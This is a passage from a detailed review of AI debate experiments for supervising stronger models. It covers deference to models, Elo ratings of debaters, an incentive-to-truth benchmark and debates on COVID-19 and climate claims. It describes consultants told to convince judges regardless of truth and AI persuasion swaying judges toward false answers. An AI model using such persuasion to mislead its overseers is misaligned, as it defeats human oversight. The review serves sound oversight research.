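| Hidden text | 88% | 7.3 points | Higher with open consultancy |
| Closed | 84% | 5.25 points | About equal when Pro 1.5 judged; higher with open consultancy for weaker judges |
| Images | 71% | 2.4 points | About equal (only Pro 1.5 judged) |

When Pro 1.5 judged closed questions, debate gained about five points on the wrong choices for each point it lost on the right ones. The gain per point lost was smaller with the weaker judges, which matter most for supervising a stronger model. The required ratio of gains to losses also rises with the model's accuracy, from 19 at 95% to 99 at 99%.

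A judge could also accept whatever the model says without evaluating it. The judge's accuracy would then be exactly *p*, which is 84% on closed questions. Where a stronger model is available, debate therefore has to beat deference as well as direct answering.

### People judging a model that is usually right

In an experiment, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) found that deferring to the model did better than relying on human judgement. They suspected that a supervisor who expects a model to be right would find it hard to notice when it is wrong, because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

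The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, because few participants would know the answers. Participants stated an initial answer and how sure they were of it, chatted freely with GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

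Before chatting, half of the participants also read an argument that the model had written for each answer. This one-turn debate resembled the double consultancy that Arnesen and colleagues had tested.

Participants learned something from the model, since their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. But GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%, a statistically significant difference, so they would have done better by always copying its answer.

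The formula shows where they lost ground. The 192 participants gave 768 answers, and the model was wrong on 192 of those questions. Participants answered 72 of them correctly, or 37.5%. For their overall accuracy to be 71%, they must have been right on about 82% of the other 576 questions:

0.75 × 82% + 0.25 × 37.5% ≈ 71%.

Someone who always copied the model would have scored 100% on the 576 questions it got right and 0% on the 192 it got wrong. Participants, using their own judgement, scored 18 points lower on the first group and 37.5 points higher on the second. At *p* = 0.75, they needed to gain three points for each point lost, or 54 points, to match the overall score from copying.

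Even the gain of 37.5 points overstates how well people caught the model's mistakes. In 20 of the 72 conversations, GPT-3.5 supported the correct answer, although it had given a wrong one when the researchers first asked. In another 12, the participant found nothing useful, clicked the opposite of what they meant, already knew the answer or looked it up elsewhere. In the remaining 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the correct answer together from its replies, or both.

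### Showing people both arguments

Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not. Recchia and colleagues had predicted an overall benefit, but the difference was not significant. On the questions that the model had got wrong, reading both arguments did improve accuracy (p < 0.001). They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test with the same p-value would be, but it matches what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges.

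If the arguments made no difference when the model was right, the four-point overall gain in accuracy would imply a gain of roughly 16 points when it was wrong. But a simple comparison of two groups of 96 answers would need a gap of about 23 points to reach p < 0.001. Given the four-point overall gain, a gap that large would mean that the arguments also lowered people's accuracy by two or three points when the model was right.

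Part of the improvement may have come from general caution. After chatting with the model, people who had not read the arguments raised their odds on its answer about fivefold, while those who had read them raised theirs about threefold. Reading the arguments did not significantly increase the difference between how far people moved towards correct answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones (p = 0.48). It also made their stated probabilities less accurate by the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast.

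Offering money did not help either. Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if another AI became substantially more accurate by imitating the way they questioned the model. They did no better than the rest.

A larger study in the same paper suggests that judges may trust the model too much even when they can check the facts. The researchers showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions and let them research each one online. Half also got suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up, but these did not make them more accurate. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

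In the conference version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues note that they tested only simple methods, and that debates with several turns might do better. They also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022 by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a model about MMLU questions beat both the model and unaided people. But participants sent fewer messages before a correct answer (4.5 on average) than before a wrong one (5.6), so it isn't clear that long questioning helped. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

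### Why training may need the wrong cases more

Overall accuracy is the right measure for someone who wants an answer now. Deferring to the model does well by that measure, but it is useless for training, because a judge that accepts every answer rewards wrong answers as much as right ones.

For training, the relevant measure is how much more often the judge endorses right answers than wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues' participants endorsed the model's answer about 82% of the time when it was right and at most 63% when it was wrong, a gap of about 20 points. Always endorsing the model's answer would have been more accurate overall (75% against the participants' 71%), but the gap would have been zero. The gap doesn't depend on *p*, so debate can make up for each point of accuracy it loses when the model is right by gaining one point when the model is wrong, instead of 5.25.

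Kenton and colleagues still see an advantage in open debate on closed questions, even though it was no more accurate overall than open consultancy. If a judge is equally convinced by a consultant's right and wrong choices, training the model on the judge's verdicts risks reinforcing the mistakes it already makes. Debate is less likely to do that, because the judge rejects more of the wrong choices.

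The gap is still only an approximation, because it compares the judge's verdicts on different questions, and the ones the model gets wrong are probably harder. During training, a model can only change its answer to the question it is given. In a debate with two options, switching from the wrong answer to the right one increases the model's expected reward if the judge picks the right answer more than half the time. If the judge picks it less than half the time, training would reinforce the wrong answer. So for the questions a model currently gets wrong, whether judge accuracy exceeds 50% matters more than whether debate beats consultancy overall.

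Open debate also requires the opponent to attack the protagonist even when the protagonist is right, which may explain some of the accuracy that judges lose in those cases. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose freely, so that they could defend the same answer. Some of the 2026 experiments on code and logic gave critics that freedom. A 2025 study let debaters choose sides on questions of opinion, which have no answer key for checking their choices.

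## Maths debates and the effect of more persuasive debaters, 2024 to 2025

Developers who used debate for training would reward models for winning, so it matters how more persuasive debaters affect the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that they made the judge more accurate in debates about stories the judge could not read. If this also holds for maths and science, developers can train models to win without knowing the correct answers themselves, and expect more accurate verdicts. If it doesn't, the same training might make debaters more convincing on both sides without improving the judge's accuracy.

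### How Elo ratings measure persuasiveness

A debater's win rate depends on its opponents. Khan and colleagues therefore gave each debater an Elo rating, a single number fitted to the results of many debates between different models. If two debaters have ratings *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>, the chance that the judge sides with the first is

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>2</sub> − *E*<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>).

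A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters also swapped answers and debated again.

Researchers treat each debater as two players, one always arguing for the correct answer and the other for the wrong answer, and rate them separately, because an overall rating can't show whether a debater wins because it is right. When a model debates a copy of itself, the rating formula makes judge accuracy depend only on the difference between these two ratings. A difference of 200 points corresponds to 76% accuracy, which is what Khan and colleagues measured with their model judge.

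Three invented debaters show why winning more often need not help the judge.

| Debater | Rating on the correct side | Rating on the wrong side | Wins against A | Judge accuracy when it debates a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −50 | – | 64% |
| B | 250 | 150 | 74% | 64% |
| C | 300 | 100 | 73% | 76% |

B and C beat A about equally often. B is 200 points better than A whether it argues the correct side or the incorrect one, so its improvements cancel out when it debates itself. C improved more on the correct side, and only C makes the judge more accurate.

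Khan and colleagues' debaters were like C. The researchers rated 20 debaters, built from four language models that selected and revised their arguments to different degrees. Debaters with higher overall ratings gained a larger advantage from being on the correct side.

### Five debaters on closed questions

Kenton and colleagues repeated this analysis across their nine tasks in July 2024. The five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Pro 1.5 that wrote four arguments and submitted the most persuasive. Each debate had only one turn, in which both sides wrote an opening argument without seeing the other's. Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings, spread evenly over the tasks, and the researchers repeated the analysis with Pro 1.0 as the judge. (They divided by 500 instead of 400 in the formula, so a lead of 100 points means a 61% chance of winning and their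 ratings are not directly comparable with Khan and colleagues'.)

All five debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer, especially clearly on closed questions. This supports the basic assumption behind debate that the truth is easier to defend. But on closed questions, neither this advantage nor judge accuracy clearly increased with the debater's overall rating. The debaters' ratings were also closer together. On tasks with a hidden text, by contrast, stronger debaters had higher ratings and judges were more accurate.

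Selecting the best of four arguments raised Pro 1.5's rating, but it had made little difference to accuracy in the main experiment. So at least this way of making a debater more persuasive did little to help the judge.

Kenton and colleagues still found that stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate on average across all tasks. They call this a weakly positive sign for debate and suspect that the larger effect Khan and colleagues found may not generalise well beyond the QuALITY stories.

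The analysis is a limited test of how debate would work with a weak judge, because none of the five debaters was more capable than Pro 1.5, the main judge. Some debaters were clearly more capable than the judge only when Pro 1.0 judged, and those results were similar, except that Gemma 7B did relatively better. The sample was also small enough that a gentle upward trend could easily go unnoticed. If the 512 pairings covered all nine tasks, about 280 were on closed questions, or 28 for each of the ten possible pairs of debaters.

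Judges may also have preferences unrelated to the quality of an argument. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. Kenton and colleagues speculate that models favour text written by their own family of models. If so, a debater's Elo rating partly reflects how similar its writing is to the judge's.

### Seven debaters on primary-school maths

*Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa, August 2024) looked at maths alone, with more debaters and a wider range of judges. It used GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems also used in one of Kenton and colleagues' closed tasks. For each of 100 problems, the researchers generated a wrong answer and a worked solution supporting it, so the judge again had two options.

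The four judges were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. All four also served as debaters, along with Llama 2 13B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As in the Elo analysis of Kenton and colleagues, debates lasted one turn, and each debater faced every other to produce the ratings. The researchers compared debate with direct answering and with assigned consultancy, and checked whether judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings.

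Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat direct answering. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Assigned consultancy is easy to beat, so the narrow win over it is weak support for debate.

These results agree with those of Kenton and colleagues, but 100 questions are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. If debates change the judge's verdict as often as assumed earlier, the difference from direct answering must reach nearly nine points to be significant for a given judge and debater. The wide range of judges makes the finding more convincing than a single judge would, although they all answered the same 100 questions.

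The rankings also raise doubts about what the Elo ratings measured. The table shows how each debater ranked with each judge, where 1 is the most persuasive.

| Debater | Llama 2 7B judging | Llama 3 8B judging | GPT-3.5 Turbo judging | GPT-4o judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
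| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

GPT-4o was one of the two most capable debaters, but when ranked for persuasiveness it came last with two judges and never placed higher than fifth. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, ranked above it with every judge, including GPT-4o itself. Persuasiveness in this experiment therefore did not depend mainly on skill at maths. Accuracy did not rise with persuasiveness, but this is much weaker evidence about whether accuracy would rise with the debaters' ability.

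Panickssery and colleagues found some evidence that judges preferred models similar to themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with its own copy, and Llama 2 7B with the larger Llama 2 13B. Similarity can't fully explain the judges' preferences, because GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B each placed their own copy fifth.

### Measuring the incentive to tell the truth

The same three researchers later argued that judge accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. In April 2025 Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed the agent score difference, which measures how much more an AI gains by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one. It requires two runs of each question:

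agent score difference = log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>F</sub>

Here *p*<sub>T</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and *p*<sub>F</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their logs is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than one because they come from separate conversations.

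In this example, the judge picks the correct answer in the first conversation and the wrong one in the second, so its accuracy is 50%. A judge that believed every consultant completely would also score 50%, but its agent score difference would be zero. The agent score difference therefore shows that the first judge gives an AI some reason to be truthful, even though that judge can still be fooled.

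Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also wanted a measure that would not reward blind trust. When free to choose an answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct one on more than 90% of the GSM8K questions they tried, so a judge that always deferred to it would be very accurate. That judge's agent score difference would again be zero, because it would have accepted the false answer just as readily if Claude had argued for it.

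In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the right and wrong answers that people endorsed came from different questions. The agent score difference instead compares the right and wrong answers to the same question. It also removes the need to decide how often a consultant should lie.

When two copies of a model debate simultaneously, the new measure is equivalent to scoring the judge. The debate looks the same whichever copy is being evaluated, so the probabilities must add up to one. The measure makes the most difference in consultancy, where the judge hears only one side at a time.

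### The benchmark experiment

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried out the measure on 100 GSM8K questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. To create a capability gap, they used stronger models to argue and gave some of them a calculator that the judge did not have. The five AIs were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without the calculator, and DeepSeek V3 without it.

The way the researchers produced the wrong answers limited how useful the calculator could be. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for solutions with conceptual mistakes, such as subtracting two numbers in the wrong order, and told it to avoid arithmetic errors because the debaters would have calculators. A debater can use a calculator to check the result of a subtraction, but not to work out which number to subtract from which.

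The experiment compared direct answering, debate, consultancy in which the judge asked questions, and a version in which the judge read a single argument and asked no questions. The researchers called the last method "propaganda" and used it as a simple model of RLHF. They calculated the results with a squared-error version of the measure, which simplifies to 2(*p*<sub>T</sub> − *p*<sub>F</sub>) and runs from −2 to 2.

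| Method | Agent score difference | Change in the difference as the AI's expected score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 1.24 | – |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 12.1 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | −7.2 to 6.8 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.7 to 2.0 |

All four versions of debate did slightly better than direct answering. Converted to the average probability that the judge gave the correct answer, the scores were about 81% for direct answering and 85% or 86% for simultaneous debate. The judge already did well on its own, so debate had little room to improve on it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative, and call for more questions and a wider range of models.

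The judge did far worse with consultancy than when it read a single argument and asked no questions. The researchers think its questions gave the consultant more opportunities to manipulate the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' exchange about Go, by contrast, questioning exposed a false claim. But the questions may not explain the whole gap, because the instructions also differed. The consultant was told that it did not matter whether its answer or arguments were correct, and that its sole goal was to convince the judge. The instructions for the single argument also asked for the strongest possible case, but did not include that remark.

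The last column addresses the claim about persuasiveness. The researchers used an AI's expected score instead of Elo ratings. This is the average of its scores for arguing each answer, weighted by how often it would choose each one. They assumed it would choose the higher-scoring answer more often, but not always. With their settings, a difference of 1.4 means it argues for the truth about 80% of the time, and a difference of 0.3 means about 57%.

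In all four versions of debate, AIs with higher expected scores had a stronger incentive to tell the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say this reproduces Khan and colleagues' result, although in August 2024 they had found no such trend on problems from the same dataset.

The new result is weaker evidence than it appears, partly because it comes from only five AIs and one judge. Also, when a model debates a copy of itself, the agent score difference and the expected score both depend on the probability that the judge gives the correct answer. If that probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the agent score difference rises from 1.2 to 1.6 and the expected score from about −0.36 to −0.29. The two can therefore rise together simply because of how the researchers defined them. An Elo rating is less affected by this problem because it comes from debates against other models.

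### Why persuasiveness made so little difference

Kenton and colleagues' five debaters had a narrow range of ratings on closed questions, which may explain the flat trend, because a trend is hard to detect over a narrow range. Gemma 7B is much less capable than Pro 1.5, so something must have kept the difference in capability from affecting the judge's decisions.

The most likely cause is that the judge often worked out the answer itself. Kenton and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that judges depend more on the debaters when a text is hidden. If a judge ignores the arguments on 80% of questions, two debaters who argue both sides of each question will each win half of those debates. A debater that wins 75% of the remaining debates will then win only 55% overall, and its lead on Khan and colleagues' scale will shrink from 191 points to 35. Every debater will also seem to have a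 large advantage on the correct side, however badly it argues, because the judge would have chosen that answer anyway. Both effects match what Kenton and colleagues found.

This explanation fits the weakest judges less well. Llama 2 7B probably could not solve many of the maths problems, so it had more reason to rely on the debaters. But it may have been unable to tell a sound solution from an unsound one, and voted for whichever was written in a familiar style. A flat trend could then have opposite causes in strong and weak judges, and debate could still help judges in between. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) interprets Kenton and colleagues' accuracy results in a similar way. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) recommends checking beforehand that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and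 that the judge uses criticism to check the answer instead of taking it on trust.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a third possibility, that the debaters' honesty training made them bad at lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used a similar rating method on questions of opinion, and the finding in its title gives this explanation some support. A capable model can usually solve a primary-school maths problem, so a wrong answer it has to defend will usually conflict with its own.

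A debater that is reluctant to lie can be less persuasive than its opponent but make the judge more accurate. For example, one debater might concede whenever it is on the wrong side, while its opponent always argues its case. If the first debater is on the right side half the time, and the judge sides with it in 80% of those debates, it wins 40% of debates overall and gets the lower rating. But two copies of it would lead the judge to the correct answer every time, because the copy on the wrong side would concede.

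This might explain why GPT-4o ranked so low in the maths debates, though someone would have to check the transcripts for concessions to be sure. It would also mean that some of the accuracy in these experiments came from the debaters' honesty, which a supervisor can't count on. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with models trained only to be helpful. Another option is to train the debaters to win, as researchers did with maths problems in 2026, so that the debater on the wrong side learns to defend its answer as well as it can.

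## Contested claims about COVID-19 and climate, 2025

People usually care more about vaccines, masks and lockdowns than about which answer to a maths problem is right, and a judge who already has a view may accept whichever debater agrees with it. Irving and colleagues asked in 2018 whether this belief bias would make people poor judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied the question in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* by having people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge debates on the subject.

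The public disagrees about the claims in this experiment, but each had a correct answer that experts had checked against scientific papers, so the researchers could mark a judge right or wrong. Judge accuracy can be measured only on factual claims like these. Two people can agree on every fact about school closures during the pandemic and still disagree about whether governments should have closed schools.

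### The claims and the judges

The researchers took their claims from Check-COVID, a dataset of news claims about COVID-19. They used GPT-4o to select claims whose false version would sound plausible, whose wording did not give away the answer, and which people might judge by their existing beliefs. After a further check by hand, 121 claims remained.

One claim is that homemade cloth masks are "less effective than proper surgical ones in blocking bacterial and viral ...". Someone who holds the mainstream view that masks protect against COVID-19 might read this as a criticism of masks in general and mark it false. Someone who thinks masks are useless might mark it true just because it criticises cloth masks. But the claim compares two kinds of mask, and a general opinion about masks isn't enough to judge which kind works better.

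To find judges, the researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The final group had 68 judges, half mainstream and half sceptical. Sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. GPT-4o then matched claims to the survey questions each judge had answered, so that judges assessed claims related to their stated beliefs.

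The two groups were still almost equally accurate before they heard any argument, with mainstream judges right about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%. A person's general outlook on COVID-19 therefore did little to predict whether they would be right about a particular claim. Some of the claims also have little to do with the public dispute, such as one about whether men have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. The experiment therefore tested entrenched belief less severely than the topic suggests. Researchers returned to the problem in 2026 with judges whose beliefs they had measured or induced.

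### How a session worked

In each session, the judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds of argument followed, in which GPT-4o played every debater and consultant. In a debate, one copy argued that the claim was true and another that it was false, and the judge could question either. In assigned consultancy, a single copy defended one answer and replied to the judge's questions. The judge then answered again, gave a new confidence rating and explained the answer in writing. A session took about 11 minutes. The researchers discarded incomplete and suspiciously quick sessions, which left 448 of debate and 448 of consultancy.

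The debaters and consultants could cite web pages that the judge could not access. For each claim, the researchers ran web searches and collected reliable pages that supported the correct answer and misinformation that supported the wrong one. Search results show only short extracts, so GPT-4o expanded them to give the debaters enough to cite.

### The gain from debate and its lead over consultancy

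| Judges | Debate: first and final accuracy | Change | Consultancy: first and final accuracy | Change | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | +6.9 | 61.4% → 60.0% | −1.4 | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | +6.9 | 63.4% → 55.9% | −7.5 | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | +7.0 | 59.3% → 64.3% | +5.0 | 4.7 points |

The judge's first answer is the direct-answering baseline in this experiment, and debate improved on it by 6.9 points. Debate beat consultancy by ten points, partly because judges did slightly worse after consultancy than before it. Kenton and colleagues had already found that assigned consultancy is easy to beat.

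Measured against their own first answers, mainstream judges gained 6.9 points from debate and sceptics gained 7.0. In their abstract, Rahman and colleagues describe debate's improvement as largest for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, but that figure is debate's lead over consultancy. The lead was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy harmed them and helped the sceptics.

The paper gives conflicting p-values for debate's 4.7-point lead among sceptics. The main text gives p = 0.2, which is not statistically significant, while a chart caption gives p < 0.01. The main text is almost certainly right. With 216 debate sessions and 221 consultancy sessions, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so the lead could easily be chance. The leads for all judges and for mainstream judges are each more than three times their standard errors.

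The two groups also may not have differed in how much better they did with debate than with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues tested this with a statistical model that accounted for each person judging several claims, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). They suggest that debate "may equalize performance across belief groups", but the groups were close to equal before the debates started.

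### What a wrong consultant did to judges who were right

The consultancy results depend heavily on whether the consultant defended the correct answer. The table below shows the percentage of judges who gave the correct answer at the end.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | All judges | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
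| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% | 39.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |

When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, about half of the judges who had been right switched to it. Among mainstream judges, 46 out of 76 switched. Sceptics kept their correct answers more often, perhaps because people who distrust official advice about vaccines are also slower to trust a chatbot, though the experiment didn't test this.

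A consultant defending the truth persuaded 75% of the judges who disagreed with it, compared with 51% for a consultant defending a falsehood. So the truth had some advantage even without an opponent to point out errors, but the advantage was too small to protect judges from being persuaded of falsehoods.

When the consultant contradicted a judge's first answer, the judge switched in 60% of sessions, compared with 14% when the consultant agreed. These figures, from the table, are evidence against Rahman and colleagues' claim that disagreement with the consultant often made judges resist. Overall, judges finished on the consultant's side 73% of the time, close to the rate Arnesen and colleagues had measured with a model judge.

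The reported percentages imply that judges corrected about 45% of their wrong first answers with both debate (74 of 165) and consultancy (79 of 173). Debate did better overall because judges abandoned only 15% of their right first answers with it (43 of 283), compared with 31% with consultancy (85 of 275).

This protection was clearest among mainstream judges, who went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. For sceptics, the pattern of changes did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy (p = 0.39).

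Debate also helped judges who started with the right answer keep it, whether their initial confidence was low, moderate or high. It was less effective with judges who were confidently wrong, the group that motivated the study. Among judges who had been at least 70% sure of a wrong answer, a third changed their minds after a debate and 42% did after consultancy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

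### Confidence before and after

Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, on which lower is better, to measure how well the judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

Someone who reported 50% confidence in every answer would score 0.25. The judges did slightly worse than that before they heard any arguments, slightly better after a debate, and much worse after consultancy. They were overconfident in both protocols, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence. Among mainstream judges who started and finished with the wrong answer, confidence in that answer rose by 9.9% after debate and by 20% after consultancy.

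The scores warrant some caution because judges may not have treated the confidence scale as a probability. If they had, a judge who thought a claim had only a 30% chance of being true would have marked it false. Some judges reported confidence that low in the answer they chose, probably meaning only that they were unsure.

### A consultant that is right more often

The consultants were wrong in just over half of the sessions, and the results make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same and the consultant were right with probability *p*, accuracy would be

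0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*).

Judges with a consultant would match debate's 70.1% if the consultant were right about 70% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.7). If it were right 80% of the time, they would score about 75%, which is higher than with debate.

These rates might not hold if the consultant chose its own side. Rahman and colleagues did not run an open consultancy arm, which would have tested this, so their results do not show how debate compares with the advice people would get from an ordinary chatbot.

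### Sources that the judges could not read

The judges saw as much of the claim as the debaters did, but only the debaters had the web pages. GPT-4o also probably knew more about COVID-19 than most of the judges. The study therefore can't show whether debate helps when debaters and judges differ only in capability.

The debaters relied on this extra information. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the persuasive strategies. In both models' classifications, debaters cited conflicting evidence on about two thirds of the claims, while consultants did so on between 43% and 56%. Most of the persuasion consisted of pointing to documents that the judge could not open, and appeals to emotion and attempts to build rapport were rare.

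A gain of seven points is small given such an advantage. Khan and colleagues' human judges had gained 28 points from debates about a hidden story. One likely reason is that the story was the final authority on what had happened in it, so an accurate quotation counted as evidence. The COVID-19 debaters had sources for both answers, and some of those sources were misinformation. An accurate quotation from a misleading page doesn't show that the claim is true, and a judge who can't read the page has few ways to tell how reliable the page is.

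The experiment had no arm in which judges read the sources themselves, so nobody knows how much of the gap debate closed for the COVID-19 claims. Khan and colleagues included such an arm and could measure this. People who spent 11 minutes with the same pages might also have reached 70%, in which case the arguments would have added nothing beyond delivering the evidence. They might also have done worse, if the misinformation was convincing and nobody challenged it. Either result would have shown more about the value of debate than the comparison with consultancy does.

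### Different judges in the two protocols

All 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 had already practised on an average of six or seven claims before they judged debates.

This selection could have inflated debate's lead. The selected judges were hardly better at answering alone, since first answers were right 63.2% of the time before debates and 61.4% before consultancies. But the selection favoured people who think carefully about arguments, and they may well get more out of a debate. It may also have raised the seven-point gain, since the 17 people left out might have learned less. Comparing the debates with consultancies judged by the same 51 people would remove the effect of selection. Removing the effect of practice would take a new experiment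 in which half the judges start with debate.

### Models as judges

Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in place of the human judges. Some of these judges were GPT-4o with a persona based on one of the human participants. The persona included details such as the participant's age, education and politics, and their answers to the COVID-19 survey. GPT-4o was also the debater in every case.

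| Judge | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |

Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model far less capable than GPT-4o, judged debates just as well. Its accuracy was 19 points higher with debate than with consultancy, the largest gap for any judge. That puts its consultancy accuracy at about 52%, close to the 50% a judge would get by believing every consultant. The large gap therefore mostly reflects how easily a lone consultant could persuade Qwen.

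The comparison with direct answering is a better test of whether debate helps a model judge at all. Rahman and colleagues claim only that Qwen sometimes did better with debate than when it answered unaided. They make no such claim for GPT-4o, whose verdicts depended partly on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first. GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of text about COVID-19 and could judge many of the claims without a debate. Since the judge and the debaters were the same model, the debaters' only advantage was their sources.

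The higher accuracy with personas is surprising, because a description of a layperson with possibly mistaken beliefs should not make GPT-4o better at checking facts. Rahman and colleagues take the result as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced models, but it may have simpler causes. The personas included survey answers on matters such as hydroxychloroquine and asymptomatic transmission, which overlap with the claims and could have acted as hints whenever the participant was right. The wording of the instructions also changed. At least in consultancy, the prompts with personas had more detailed rules about evidence, and told the judge to count a point as verified only if it came with a highlighted phrase and a web address. An experiment that changed only the personas could distinguish between these explanations.

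The personas did not bring GPT-4o's verdicts on debates closer to those of the people it was imitating. It agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Rahman and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, the rate expected from guessing, but two judges who are usually right will often agree for that reason alone. If one is right 70% of the time and the other 78%, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 61% of claims. The personas had more effect in consultancy, where agreement rose from 52.2% to 64.7%.

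### The climate claims

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether the findings held for climate change, using 184 claims from the Climate-Fever dataset. In the June 2025 version of the paper, only models judged these claims. The results, presented as charts, resemble those for COVID-19. GPT-4o and Qwen became more accurate when a consultant defended the correct answer and much less accurate when it defended the wrong one. Their accuracy varied less with debate.

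The paper lists 146 of the climate claims as true and 37 as false, a total of 183. A judge that marked every claim true would score 80% without reading the arguments, higher than any judge in the COVID-19 experiment. The imbalance also distorts the consultancy results. A consultant with the correct answer will usually argue "true" and one with the wrong answer "false", so a judge that leans towards "true" will seem good at recognising honest consultants.

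The researchers balanced true and false claims for the human judges of COVID-19 claims, but describe no correction for the climate set. The simplest correction would be to calculate accuracy separately for true and false claims and average the two. A judge that always answers "true" would then score 50%. Separate calculations would also show how little data there is on the 37 false claims. With one debate for each, an accuracy of 50% on false claims would have a margin of error of about 16 points.

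The later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, published at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, includes climate results from human judges. According to its abstract, debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead was 10 points on COVID-19, so it was probably nearer 4 on climate. If the climate experiment had as many sessions as the COVID-19 one, the lead would have to exceed 6 points to be statistically significant.

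## Questions without a right answer and the debater's own belief, 2025

Each claim about COVID-19 was either true or false, so the researchers knew which debater was defending a falsehood. They did not know whether that debater was lying, because it may have believed the claim. A model that believes a false claim may defend it as effectively as its opponent defends the truth. Even if lies are harder to defend than to refute, that is no reason to expect such a debater to lose.

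Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore measured what each debater believed before it debated. They used questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, which have no answers that can be marked right or wrong. They could still see whether a debater was arguing against its own stated view.

### Finding out what a model believes

The researchers drew 300 questions from three existing datasets. MoralChoice supplied 200 scenarios in which someone must choose between two actions, and MoCa supplied 50 dilemmas from cognitive science papers. The last 50 came from BeRDS, a set of contentious questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one scenario, a scientist realises the military will probably use their invention for mass destruction, and has to decide whether to keep working on it. In another, someone who has promised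 to drive their brother home from hospital gets a last-minute ticket to a concert.

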